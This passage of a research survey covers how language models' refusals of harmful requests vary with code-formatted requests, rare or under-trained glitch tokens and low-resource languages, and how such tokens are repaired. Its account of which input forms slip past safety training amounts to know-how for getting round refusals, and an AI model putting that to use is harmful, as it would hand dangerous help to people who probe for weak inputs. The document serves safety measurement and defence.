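A harmful coding task asks for a dangerous program, such as malware, and can be written in plain English. It mainly tests whether safety training covers the topic. A harmful request written as code may be about anything, including fraud or violence, and uses the code only to express the request. It tests whether safety training covers requests in that format.

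Most safety benchmarks that *Code Red!* (2025) surveyed concern natural-language output, not programs. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious-code requests. Two of them suggest opposite effects of putting code in the request. In RMCBench, 11 models refused 40.36% of requests that described the desired program in words, but 11.52% of those that supplied code to work from. In RedCode, 19 models tested as agents rejected risky instructions more often in code than in natural language.

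Differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. RMCBench compares writing a new program with working from existing code, so the task changes along with the form of the request. In RedCode, models may have recognised a dangerous operation more easily when it was written in code than when it was described in words. RedCode also found that more capable models, such as GPT-4, wrote more sophisticated and effective harmful software, so a failure to refuse can do more damage as models improve.

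According to *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), many coding benchmarks mix requests for working malicious code with requests for security knowledge, which students and defenders also need. This is another reason refusal rates from different benchmarks are hard to compare. A model that explains how an attack works but won't write the program would look unsafe on a benchmark made up mostly of knowledge requests and safe on one made up mostly of code requests. The prompt bank labels 1,554 requests by type so that researchers can measure refusals of each type separately.

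None of these coding benchmarks measures how models handle requests on other topics that are written as code. To isolate the effect of form, researchers could write the same harmful and harmless requests in both prose and code, and ask the model to restate each request as well as respond to it. The form has weakened refusal if the model refuses the harmful requests less often in code, even though it restates them correctly in both forms and its answers to the harmless requests stay the same.

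## How to measure refusal across the range of possible inputs

Nobody seems to have published a test of refusal that samples tokens by how often they occurred in a model's training data. The proposed stratified audit would sort the vocabulary into groups by that frequency, put tokens from every group into the same harmful and harmless requests, and report a result for each group. Researchers have already tried most of its parts separately.

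### Sorting the vocabulary

The first step is to count how often each token occurs in the pretraining text and in the safety data. This is possible with fully open models such as OLMo, and Land and Bartolo have used pretraining counts for one of them. In the safety data, researchers should count requests and replies separately, because a token that occurs only in replies has never been part of a request the model had to accept or decline.

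The most informative group is probably the tokens that are common in pretraining but absent from the safety data. The model is well trained on these tokens but has no training examples of refusing a request that contains one. Many of them belong to code or to languages other than English, so the audit should compare tokens of the same kind, such as English word fragments with other English word fragments. Otherwise it would mostly measure differences between languages.

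When developers keep their training data secret, researchers need a substitute for the counts. Aziz and colleagues therefore grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl. For tokens, embedding norms and cosine distances could replace the pretraining counts if the model's weights are public. Comparing the input embeddings before and after fine-tuning might show which tokens were missing from the fine-tuning text, but not which were missing from the safety examples in particular.

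### Matched requests and controls

In the second step, every request would appear in five versions.

| Added to the request | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Gives the normal refusal rate |
| A common token | Shows the effect of adding any string |
| The same common string, split into smaller tokens | Shows the effect of splitting |
| A rare token | Combines all the effects |
| The same rare string, split into common tokens | Keeps the unusual text but removes the rare token |

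If *R* is the refusal rate for harmful requests, the effect of the rare token itself is

$$D = (R_{\text{rare, split}} - R_{\text{rare, whole}}) - (R_{\text{common, split}} - R_{\text{common, whole}})$$

Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests when a rare token is whole and 88% when the same string is split up. With a common token, it refuses 92% when the token is whole and 90% when it is split. Splitting raises refusal by 18 points for the rare token and lowers it by 2 for the common one, so *D* is 18 − (−2) = 20 points. The two split versions differ by only two points, so the unusual text by itself makes little difference.

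Tang and colleagues come closest to this step. They compared unrepaired and repaired glitch tokens, which correspond to the last two rows of the table, and found an unsafe rate of 23.4% before repair. They reported no results for the other three versions. Some tokens also can't have a split version. In Qwen3.8-27B, 1,473 of the 29,451 glitch tokens (5%) can't be spelled with other tokens that the model handles well, mostly because they are already very short.

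Each harmful request also needs a harmless partner on the same topic, in the same five versions, so that the audit can measure refusal selectivity. Good partners are hard to produce in large numbers because people write them slowly and fixed templates produce requests that are too easy for well-trained models. *ORFuzz* (2025), a program that searches for over-refusal, instead generates harmless requests automatically and spreads its search across safety categories. Over-refusal rates differed between categories, which is a good reason to match the topics.

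Using the same requests in every version also makes the comparison more precise. Say a model refuses 270 of 300 harmful requests with a common token and 249 with a rare one, a difference of 7 percentage points. If it refuses 30 of the requests only with the common token and 9 only with the rare one, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 3 to 11 points. With two separate sets of 300 requests, the interval would be about 2 to 12 points.

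### Scoring refusal, help and comprehension

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, developed a benchmark that scores how much an answer would help someone with a harmful aim. It contains 313 requests in six categories that the major developers all prohibit, such as violence and disinformation. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal and rates it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

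$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

If an answer doesn't refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, its score is (0.75 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.63. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content.

This score had an average error of 0.077, on a scale from 0 to 1, when compared with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases, which treats any answer without one as harmful, had an average error of 0.580.

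Reading whole answers can change the result for unusual input. Earlier researchers reported that GPT-4 complied with 43% of harmful requests in Scots Gaelic, and their example was a truncated answer that seemed to contain dangerous instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, they found the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

The refusal mark alone can be misleading, because the StrongREJECT rubric also counts an answer as a refusal if it contains nothing relevant or nothing specific. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for judges of harmfulness, reproduces this rule. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) bases its refusal rate on that mark and leaves out the other two ratings. A rare token that made a model write nonsense would raise a refusal rate measured this way.

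The audit therefore needs a separate score for comprehension. To separate ability from willingness, Souly and colleagues gave altered harmful requests to Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety fine-tuning, and gave GPT-4o 171 harmless exam questions altered in the same ways. The alterations that made safety-trained models refuse least also tended to lower Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's accuracy.

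Both checks could work for rare tokens, but the first would require a version of the audited model without safety training, rather than Dolphin, because every model has its own under-trained tokens. It would be easier to ask the model to restate each request, as Zhang and colleagues did with encoded text.

### Allowing for the judge's mistakes

An automated judge can mislabel safe answers much more often than unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people and an automated judge labelled the same 500 answers. The judge missed 3 of the 186 answers that people considered unsafe, but it flagged 43 of the 314 that people considered safe. With this judge, a group of tokens that never caused an unsafe answer would still have a measured unsafe rate of about 14%.

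Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for such mistakes. If *q* is the measured rate, *s* the chance that the judge flags an unsafe answer and *m* the chance that it flags a safe one, the estimated true rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{q-m}{s-m}$$

For a measured rate of 20% and the error rates from *SARSteer*, this gives (0.200 − 0.137) / (0.984 − 0.137), or about 7.4%.

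The estimate is uncertain because both the test answers and the human-labelled answers are samples. With 1,000 test answers and the 500 labelled ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 12%. Roughly two thirds of the variance comes from the labelled answers, so more human labels would narrow the interval more than additional test requests would.

The correction still works if the share of unsafe answers differs between the labelled set and the test set. But *s* and *m* have to be the same in both sets, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that they often aren't. It compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from tests designed to get past refusals. The judges' accuracy varied with the model and the type of test, and in balanced samples it was often close to 50%.

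That result applies to difficult cases, because people labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of these answers (22%) were harmful, although the paper prints the figure as 78%. The study also can't show how many harmful answers the first judge missed. A stratified audit should therefore collect human labels in every token group and include answers that the judge considered safe.

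Human checks matter most when real failures are rare. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 1,836 altered versions of requests from SORRY-Bench. By majority vote, three judges flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with an altered one. In only 19 of these could people confirm that the altered request had kept its harmful intent and that the model had really complied. This lowers the failure rate from about 8.5% to 0.5% of all answers to altered requests. The true rate could be somewhat higher, because people checked only the flagged cases.

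### How many trials each group needs

Llama 3 has 128,256 vocabulary entries. Suppose researchers draw 300 of them at random and put each into a different harmful request, and the model refuses every time. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.0099$$

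The researchers could then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. But 1% of this vocabulary is still about 1,280 tokens, and they could all belong to the same group.

The next table divides the vocabulary into four groups. The last group's size is the number of under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in Llama 3 8B, and the other sizes are invented for illustration.

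| Group | Tokens | Expected number among 300 | Upper bound if none fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common in pretraining, present in safety data | 30,000 | 70 | 4% |
| Common in pretraining, absent from safety data | 85,000 | 199 | 1.5% |
| Rare in pretraining | 12,700 | 30 | 10% |
| Severely under-trained | 556 | 1 | 95% |

The pooled sample gives almost no information about the smallest group. If half of that group's tokens caused failures and no other tokens did, the overall failure rate would be 0.2%, and a pooled sample of 300 would contain no failures 52% of the time. A sample of ten tokens from that group alone would include at least one failure 99.9% of the time.

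With 300 trials in each of the four groups, or 1,200 in total, the audit could bound each group's failure rate at about 1%. To be 95% confident in all four bounds at once, it would need about 440 trials per group. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound from 300 trials without a flagged answer rises to about 1.25%.

The 300 trials should use 300 different tokens. A faulty token may fail in nearly every request, so testing ten tokens in 30 requests each could provide little more information than testing each of the ten once. If none of the ten failed, that would only show that fewer than about 26% of the tokens in the group are faulty.

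Testing 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests in nine versions each would produce 5,400 answers. One version is the request with nothing added, and the other eight add one whole or one split token from each of the four groups. The automated part is cheap, since Souly and colleagues ran and graded about 3,750 answers for less than a dollar. They spent their 2,500-dollar budget for human labelling on 1,361 answers. At that price, labelling 200 answers in each group would cost about 1,500 dollars.

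StrongREJECT has just enough requests for the harmful half of this test, but Souly and colleagues caution that its 313 requests are too few to measure a model's robustness definitively.

### Average rates and worst cases

A low average failure rate can be misleading, because someone who wants harmful help can try many inputs and needs only one to work. If each of *k* tokens fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one fails is

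$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Tokens tried | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63.2% |

Tokens may not fail independently, in which case the chance of at least one failure can be anywhere from *p* to *kp*, up to a maximum of 100%. For 100 tokens that each fail on 1% of requests, the chance ranges from 1%, if all the tokens fail on the same requests, to 100%, if every request fails with exactly one token.

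Under-trained tokens probably tend to fail together. The vectors of unseen tokens can drift towards each other during training, so a model may treat many of them alike. Some requests are also close to the threshold for refusal, so almost any change could make the model comply. For the same average failure rate, both effects would make the chance of at least one failure lower than the formula predicts.

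Failures are more worrying in practice if the same 1% of tokens fail with every request, because someone who has found one of them can keep using it. The audit should therefore retest every failing token in new requests and report how failures are distributed across both tokens and requests.

The average and the worst case can be far apart. Souly and colleagues tested 37 ways of altering requests on three models. No single method averaged a score above 0.74, and most scored far lower. When they took the highest-scoring method for each request, the average rose to between 0.95 and 0.99.

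Taking the worst result also selects for the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm on 100 safe answers. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a method that samples many answers per request had the highest success rate according to the judge but the lowest after correction for false alarms. People should therefore confirm the failures behind any worst-case figure.

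Researchers can also try to predict worst cases from a small sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error on a logarithmic scale was 1.67, compared with 2.37 for a method that assumes a log-normal distribution. If these are natural logarithms, the better forecasts were typically off by a factor of about five. These forecasts extrapolate from the sampled queries, so they can't account for a group of tokens missing from the sample.

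### How close existing tests come

Software engineers use coverage criteria to measure how much of a program a set of tests exercises. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to safety tests for language models. It finds 64 main directions in the activations that 100 harmful requests produce. Six measures show how many of these directions a set of tests activates, how strongly, and in what combinations.

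On SORRY-Bench, adding harmless requests raised the combined RACC score by only 0.76%, while older measures based on individual neurons rose by 21.56%. Wei and colleagues designed the score to ignore both these additions and requests that repeat the same meaning in other words. If that works as intended, testing the same request with a rare token, or split into tokens differently, would add little to the score. RACC therefore measures which kinds of harm a set of tests includes, but not which forms of input. For a stratified audit, a simpler criterion would be the share of token groups with enough trials.

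Moshood and colleagues vary the form of requests systematically. Their program replaces words, paraphrases sentences, switches between first and third person, and swaps the social group that a request mentions. It then discards ungrammatical results and any text whose perplexity under GPT-2 is more than twice that of the original. It also avoids inserting uncommon words. These restrictions keep the requests natural, but they also exclude much of the unusual input that a stratified audit is meant to test.

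Their study also shows that a benchmark may test little of a developer's documentation. They found 56 safety claims in the system cards for the two models. Prompts could test 29 of these claims, but only 17 of those 29 matched any of the 97 requests they had selected from SORRY-Bench.

The closest existing studies are Aziz and colleagues' comparison across languages and Tang and colleagues' comparison of whole and split tokens. Combining the two would provide much of the proposed design, but researchers would still have to add the training counts, the common-token controls and a separate comprehension score.

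## Repairing faulty tokens

Once developers know which tokens a model mishandles, they can change something inside the model, as GlitchProber, GlitchEdit and GlitchCleaner do. They can also leave the model unchanged and give it different tokens that spell the same text, as GlitchPatch does.

### Repairs inside the model

*GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2's activations on normal tokens and glitch tokens. The differences were largest from about the 19th of 32 layers onwards, so the disturbance seems to grow as it passes through the network. Its method pushes these activations back towards normal values while the model runs.

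GlitchProber uses a sample of normal tokens to find neurons that are active for more than 99% of them and neurons that are inactive for all of them. A neuron counts as active if its activation is above 1. When the input contains a glitch token, GlitchProber adds a constant β to the activation of each normally active neuron and divides the activation of each normally inactive one by a constant α. With β = 1.5 and α = 4, an activation of 0.2 in a normally active neuron rises to 1.7, and an activation of 6 in a normally inactive one falls to 1.5.

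Zhang and colleagues tried those fixed values on five models and repaired 36.79% of glitch tokens. Calculating α and β from the differences measured in each model raised the rate to 50.06%. The correction doesn't depend on the string a token stands for, so it gives the model no information about how that token is spelled, which probably limits the method.

GlitchEdit changes the token's row in the embedding table and needs no training. As Tang and colleagues set it up for their comparison with GlitchPatch, it mixes the faulty row *e* with the rows *n* of between one and ten normal neighbours. With a plain average of *k* neighbours, the new row would be

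$$e' = (1-\theta)\,e + \theta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} n_j$$

GlitchEdit tries values of θ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the old row if no mixture passes a behavioural test. Mixing makes the most sense if the neighbours are related in meaning to the token, but those of a severely under-trained token may not be, because training hardly moved its row.

Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add a small trainable branch to the later layers, using the low-rank adaptation that many developers use for cheap fine-tuning. A gate *g* switches the branch on and off:

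$$W' = W + g\,BA$$

The gate is 1 if the input contains a token from a list of known glitch tokens, and 0 otherwise. The thin matrices *A* and *B* have rank 4 and add less than 0.1% to the model's parameters. Fan and colleagues train them on examples that pair a request to repeat a glitch token with the correct answer.

They call the repair lossless because the original model runs unchanged while the gate is closed. Average benchmark scores stayed almost the same, but Gemma 2B's score on mathematics problems fell from 10.99 to 9.33, and its score on a general knowledge test rose from 38.14 to 40.27. Glitch tokens in some of the questions may have opened the gate. Fan and colleagues found 29,831 glitch tokens in Gemma 2B, about 12% of its vocabulary.

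Fine-tuning the whole model without a gate can do much more damage. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 repetition examples, its score on the same four-option knowledge test fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. With GlitchProber, the score fell to 41.7%.

### Why deleting the merge makes things worse

A simpler idea is to stop the tokenizer from producing the faulty token by deleting the merge rule that creates it. BPE creates each token by merging two shorter ones, so without the rule the two parts would stay separate. But longer tokens may depend on the same merge. In the toy vocabulary from the start of this report, "new" is a leftover fragment, and the tokenizer builds "newest" by merging "new" with "est". Without the merge that creates "new", it would split the common word "newest" into "ne + w + est".

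Tang and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3.8-27B. Its vocabulary contains the glitch token "rastructure", which the tokenizer also uses to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed at least one of the three GlitchQuiz tasks.

They deleted the last merge of every known glitch token in two models at once.

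| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens fixed | about 8,100 | about 12,000 |
| Normal tokens broken | about 10,300 | about 14,200 |
| Glitch tokens before | 17.17% of vocabulary | 11.86% |
| Glitch tokens after | 18.91% of vocabulary | 12.74% |

Deleting earlier merges as well broke still more normal tokens, without consistently fixing more faulty ones.

Standard benchmarks could miss much of this damage. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, deleted 149,802 merges from the tokenizer of Qwen2 7B, which has 151,645 tokens. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell only from 65.6% to 62.8%. But when the model continued scientific abstracts, its score for how closely the text resembled human writing fell from 0.904 to 0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1.

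### How GlitchPatch chooses a split

GlitchPatch avoids this damage by making replacements after tokenization. "Infrastructure" is still a single token, and GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only where it appears as a separate token. It takes the replacements from a table that the developer prepares in advance.

To fill the table, GlitchPatch looks for the best split of each glitch token. It considers every sequence of normal tokens that spells the same bytes, including splits that BPE would never produce. A split may add at most eight tokens. Running full tests on every candidate would take too long, so GlitchPatch first ranks them by a rough score:

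$$J(p) = \sum_j f(v_j) + 0.5\sum_j f(v_{j-1},v_j) + 0.02\,\Delta$$

Here *f* is the share of three short tests that the model fails, either on a single token *v* or on two neighbouring tokens together, and Δ is the number of added tokens. Lower scores are better. The eight best candidates go on to fuller testing, where each must first pass one repetition, one spelling and one length test. GlitchPatch then compares the survivors on 12 more prompts:

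$$U = \frac{N_{\text{fixed}}}{12} - 2\,\frac{N_{\text{broken}}}{m_+} - 0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

The model passes *m*₊ of these prompts with the original token. *N* fixed is the number of prompts it failed before and now passes, and *N* broken is the number it passed before and now fails.

Suppose a model passes 5 of the 12 prompts when "rastructure" is a single token. The table compares three possible splits, using invented test results.

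| Split | Added tokens | *J* | Fixed | Broken | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra + structure | 1 | 0.19 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 |
| rast + ruct + ure | 2 | 0.37 | 7 | 1 | 0.18 |
| single letters | 10 | – | – | – | over the limit |

For "ra + structure", the model handles both tokens well but fails one of three tests on the pair, so *J* is 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.02, or about 0.19. The split's utility is 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8, or about 0.50. The three-token split fixes all seven failures but breaks one prompt that used to work. The broken prompt lowers utility by 2 × 1/5 = 0.40, nearly five times as much as a fixed prompt adds. Length has little effect, since even eight added tokens lower utility by only 0.02.

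GlitchPatch picks "ra + structure" because its utility is the highest and exceeds the minimum of 0.05. The split must then pass four more prompts. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token. It doesn't try the runner-up, because testing candidates until one passed would make these prompts part of the selection.

The formula doesn't work for a token if the model fails all 12 prompts with it, because *m*₊ would be zero. GlitchPatch doesn't repair these tokens, although they may need it most. In Qwen3.8-27B, they make up only about 0.1% of glitch tokens.

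Choosing a split for each token fixes many more tokens than applying the same rule to all of them. Tang and colleagues fixed 41.86% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B by replacing each one with the two tokens it was merged from and leaving the rest of the vocabulary unchanged. Searching only among splits from each token's own merge history fixed 73.82%, and the full search fixed 87.50%. Testing only the candidate with the best rough score fixed 71.83%, so the score is useful but not enough by itself.

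### Results on ten models

The comparison covered ten open models with vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. A token counted as fixed if it passed all three GlitchQuiz tasks after the repair.

| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Normal tokens broken | Preparation | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 382 | 2.2 hours | 9.2% |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 182 | 4.3 hours | None |
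| GlitchCleaner | Adds a gated branch | 70.73% | 713 | 10.4 hours | 1.0% |
| GlitchPatch | Input tokens | 85.10% | 0 | 0.9 hours | Under 0.1% |

The fix rates, preparation times and delays are averages, with preparation timed on eight A100 processors. The broken-token counts are totals across all ten models. GlitchPatch had the highest fix rate of the four in every model, ranging from 80.50% in the smaller Gemma 4 model to 91.04% in Llama 3.1 70B.

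GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because its table contains only glitch tokens. Its advantage over the other repairs is small, since even GlitchCleaner broke fewer than one in 2,000 of the ten models' about 1.58 million normal tokens.

The delay depends heavily on the implementation. Fan and colleagues measured 66.3 tokens per second for the original Llama 2, 62.8 with GlitchCleaner (about 5% slower) and 11.8 with a simple version of GlitchProber (about 82% slower). These slowdowns are far larger than those in the table. The figure for GlitchPatch assumes that one request in ten contains a token from GlitchPatch's own table. Those requests take 0.33% to 0.71% longer.

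GlitchPatch left 12.5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B faulty, including the 5% that have no other usable split. For another 5.6%, no candidate split had a high enough utility, and 1.7% received a replacement that failed the final test. Tokens with more possible splits were easier to repair. GlitchPatch fixed 85.4% of those with one to three and 98.7% of those with more than 50. GlitchEdit or GlitchCleaner could be tried on the tokens with no other split, since neither method needs one.

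A token can pass these tests and still cause errors in ordinary use. Tang and colleagues also had five models answer questions about things whose names contain a glitch token, copy sentences containing one, and complete code that used one as an identifier. Average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8% with GlitchPatch and to 57.9% with GlitchCleaner. Without results for ordinary names and identifiers, it's hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the tokens rather than the difficulty of the tasks.

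### Why earlier papers report higher rates

GlitchCleaner repaired an average of 86.88% of glitch tokens in its own paper, but 70.73% in the later comparison. GlitchProber's rate also fell in that comparison, from 50.06% to 24.63%.

The added spelling and length tests don't seem to explain the lower rates, even though both of the original averages cover only tokens that failed a repetition test. In a separate test on Llama 2, GlitchCleaner repaired 94.43% of the tokens that failed a spelling test and 92.45% of those that failed a length test. When Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that failed repetition, their averages were slightly lower, at 68.3% for GlitchCleaner and 22.9% for GlitchProber. Newer models don't explain GlitchCleaner's lower rate either. For Llama 3.1 8B, Fan and colleagues report a repair rate of 95.09%, while Tang and colleagues measured 68.07%.

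A more likely explanation for GlitchCleaner's results is that Fan and colleagues trained and tested it on the same tokens with the same prompt. Reusing the tokens is reasonable, because the repair only has to work for tokens on its list, but the shared prompt is a bigger problem, because the branch could learn the answers to that one question without making the tokens easier to use elsewhere.

The studies also repaired different sets of tokens. Fan and colleagues left out incomplete characters and tokens that the tokenizer can't produce, while Tang and colleagues tested the whole vocabulary. Fan and colleagues used a prompt that supplied the beginning of the answer, which makes repetition easier. They found 4,743 glitch tokens in Llama 2, while Zhang and colleagues had found 6,425. Fan and colleagues then copied GlitchProber's repair rates from its original paper, so they compared the two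 methods on different lists of tokens.

GlitchProber doesn't learn answers to a prompt, so the drop in its rate must have other causes. The ten models in the later comparison are mostly newer than the five in the original paper, and GlitchProber's settings may have suited them less well.

### Preventing faulty tokens

Developers can avoid many faulty tokens by building the tokenizer from the same text they use to train the model. GPT-NeoX, which was built this way, had only ten confirmed under-trained tokens. It also helps to keep out strings that hardly occur outside a few sources. *From Where Words Come*, a 2026 study of tokenizers for code, compared rules for accepting merges based on where they come from. It found that variable names remained among the under-trained tokens when the rules still accepted merges from a single language or code repository. With stricter rules, most of the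 remaining under-trained tokens were leftover merge fragments.

**Removing leftover fragments.** *LiteToken* (2026) deals with these fragments without retraining the model. Like GlitchPatch, it splits unwanted tokens after the tokenizer finishes. It undoes the merge that created a fragment, and repeats this if either part is also a leftover. The toy tokenizer encodes "newer" as "new + e + r". LiteToken would split "new" into "ne + w", and then "ne" into "n + e", so the model would receive five single letters. The word "newest" would remain one token.

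LiteToken always splits tokens by their merge history, whereas GlitchPatch tests which split the model handles best. GlitchPatch's results suggest that a fixed rule like LiteToken's would leave many glitch tokens faulty. But LiteToken targets only leftover fragments, and the rule may work better for them than for glitch tokens in general.

**Pruning the vocabulary.** Developers can also remove tokens, usually to make a model smaller. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) removes only tokens that aren't used to build longer ones, so every remaining token can still be produced. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method could remove more than 62.5% of the vocabulary without lowering scores on Estonian and English tasks that involve choosing an answer. Translation, which requires the model to write text, was more sensitive to pruning.

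Removing the least frequent tokens can do the same damage as deleting merges. In the toy sample, "new" never occurs as a token, so this rule would remove it, and the tokenizer could no longer form "newest". *The Vocabulary Tax* (2026) notes that earlier studies of pruning hadn't checked whether the rebuilt tokenizer could still produce the tokens they kept.

Pruning also involves guessing what users will type. *VocabTailor* (2025) argues that permanently removing tokens discards information too early, and instead selects a vocabulary for each task. A model pruned for English and Estonian would split text in most other languages into many more pieces. None of these studies reports whether the model still refuses harmful requests in those languages.

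A service could check requests for known faulty tokens and reject or flag any that contain them. It would have to check the tokens themselves, because a search for the string "rastructure" would also catch every request that mentions infrastructure. GlitchCleaner's gate already checks for these tokens, but nobody seems to have published a test of it as a safety filter.

Across ten models, Tang and colleagues found glitch tokens in 1.9% of ordinary benchmark questions and 7.6% of programming tasks. A filter that rejected every request containing one would therefore block about one harmless programming task in 13. A filter limited to severely under-trained tokens would block far fewer, but would miss most of the tokens behind the unsafe answers in the October study. Using the same check to replace the tokens seems better than rejecting the requests, because harmless requests can still go through.

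A model that reads text as single bytes needs only 256 vocabulary entries, and ordinary text contains nearly all of them. Such a model can't have an entry like " SolidGoldMagikarp". Each text also has only one byte sequence, so there are no non-canonical splits to feed into the model.

Byte sequences are much longer than token sequences, so they take more computation to process. The Byte Latent Transformer reduces this computation by grouping bytes into patches, using a small model to decide where each patch ends. According to *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), it performs about as well as BPE-based models with 8 billion parameters. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) compared two byte-level models with a token-based Llama 3.2 model. When the researchers made small changes to the characters in the input, the token-based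 model's accuracy fell sharply, and both byte-level models did much better.

Developers can also calculate byte probabilities from an existing token-based model without retraining it. *TokSuite* (2025) tested this on a model that used Gemma 2's tokenizer. The conversion reduced the model's sensitivity to altered text but didn't eliminate it. Some sensitivity is expected because the converted model still relies on embeddings it learned for tokens.

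A drawback of models that read bytes is that they can write invalid text. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen whenever a model's vocabulary contains an entry that isn't valid text by itself, such as a single byte of a three-byte Chinese character. Most current BPE vocabularies have this weakness too, because they also start from bytes.

Byte-level models would still have the other gaps in safety training. A request in Tajik or in a cipher differs just as much from English refusal examples when the model reads it byte by byte. None of these studies of byte-level models reports refusal rates.

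### What a repair does for refusals

Repairing a token helps the model understand a request, but whether the model then declines depends on what its safety training covers. A successful repair could lead the model to give useful help with a harmful request that it would previously have answered with nonsense.

That doesn't seem to be the usual result, since GlitchPatch reduced the average rate of unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%. But in that test the harmful meaning was in the words around the glitch token, and the model could process those words even before the repair. The repair removed a disturbance, so the model could again refuse the kind of request it had already learned to refuse.

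The result may not carry over to requests whose harmful meaning depends on the repaired token, such as a slang term or a word from a language with little training text. After GlitchPatch, the model can spell the string, but it can do that without having learned what the word means. Even if it learned the meaning in pretraining, its safety training may contain no examples of refusing requests about it. Researchers could test this with harmful and harmless requests that can't be understood without the token, asking the model to explain each request as well as answer it.

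The way a repair is trained might also affect refusals. GlitchCleaner learns only from examples in which the model follows the instruction, usually by repeating a string. A single glitch token opens its gate for the whole request, so this training could influence the model's answer even when the request is harmful. This might partly explain why GlitchCleaner left more unsafe answers than GlitchEdit despite fixing more tokens. Adding harmful requests with refusals to its training data would be a simple test of this.

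GlitchPatch could take refusal into account when it chooses a split. Its 12 prompts test only repetition, spelling and length, so two splits can score equally well even if one makes refusals less reliable. Developers could add matched harmful and harmless requests and reject any split that lowers refusal selectivity. They would need different requests for the final test, just as GlitchPatch already keeps its prompts separate.

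They would also have to repeat the search after each round of safety training, because each table is specific to one version of a model. A split that worked before fine-tuning may not work afterwards. Rebuilding the table took 0.36 to 2.08 hours across the ten models, which is short compared with the training.

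## Extending safety training to more kinds of input

To make a model refuse harmful requests in languages or formats that its safety training left out, developers can add training data, strengthen the parts of the model that several languages already share, or recalibrate the finished model so that it refuses requests it already detects as harmful. Repairing faulty tokens can't do this. How much of this work is needed depends on how far English safety training carries over by itself.

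### Whether English alone is enough

In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) trained models on RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages that favour refusals over unsafe answers. They started from two Llama 3.1 models whose refusal direction other developers had removed, and applied DPO with different mixes of languages. The table shows how often the models then answered new harmful requests unsafely.

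| Training data | Pairs | 8B: all languages | 8B: low-resource | 70B: all languages | 70B: low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

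The low-resource group consists of Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text online than Khmer or Yoruba.

Safety training in more languages helped the 70B model. After English-only training, it answered 19.8% of harmful requests in Slovenian unsafely, compared with 1.5% after training on all 12 languages. The 8B model gave fewer unsafe answers on average after training on English alone than on all 12. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that using all 12 languages gave the lowest rates for both models, but their averages for the 8B model contradict this.

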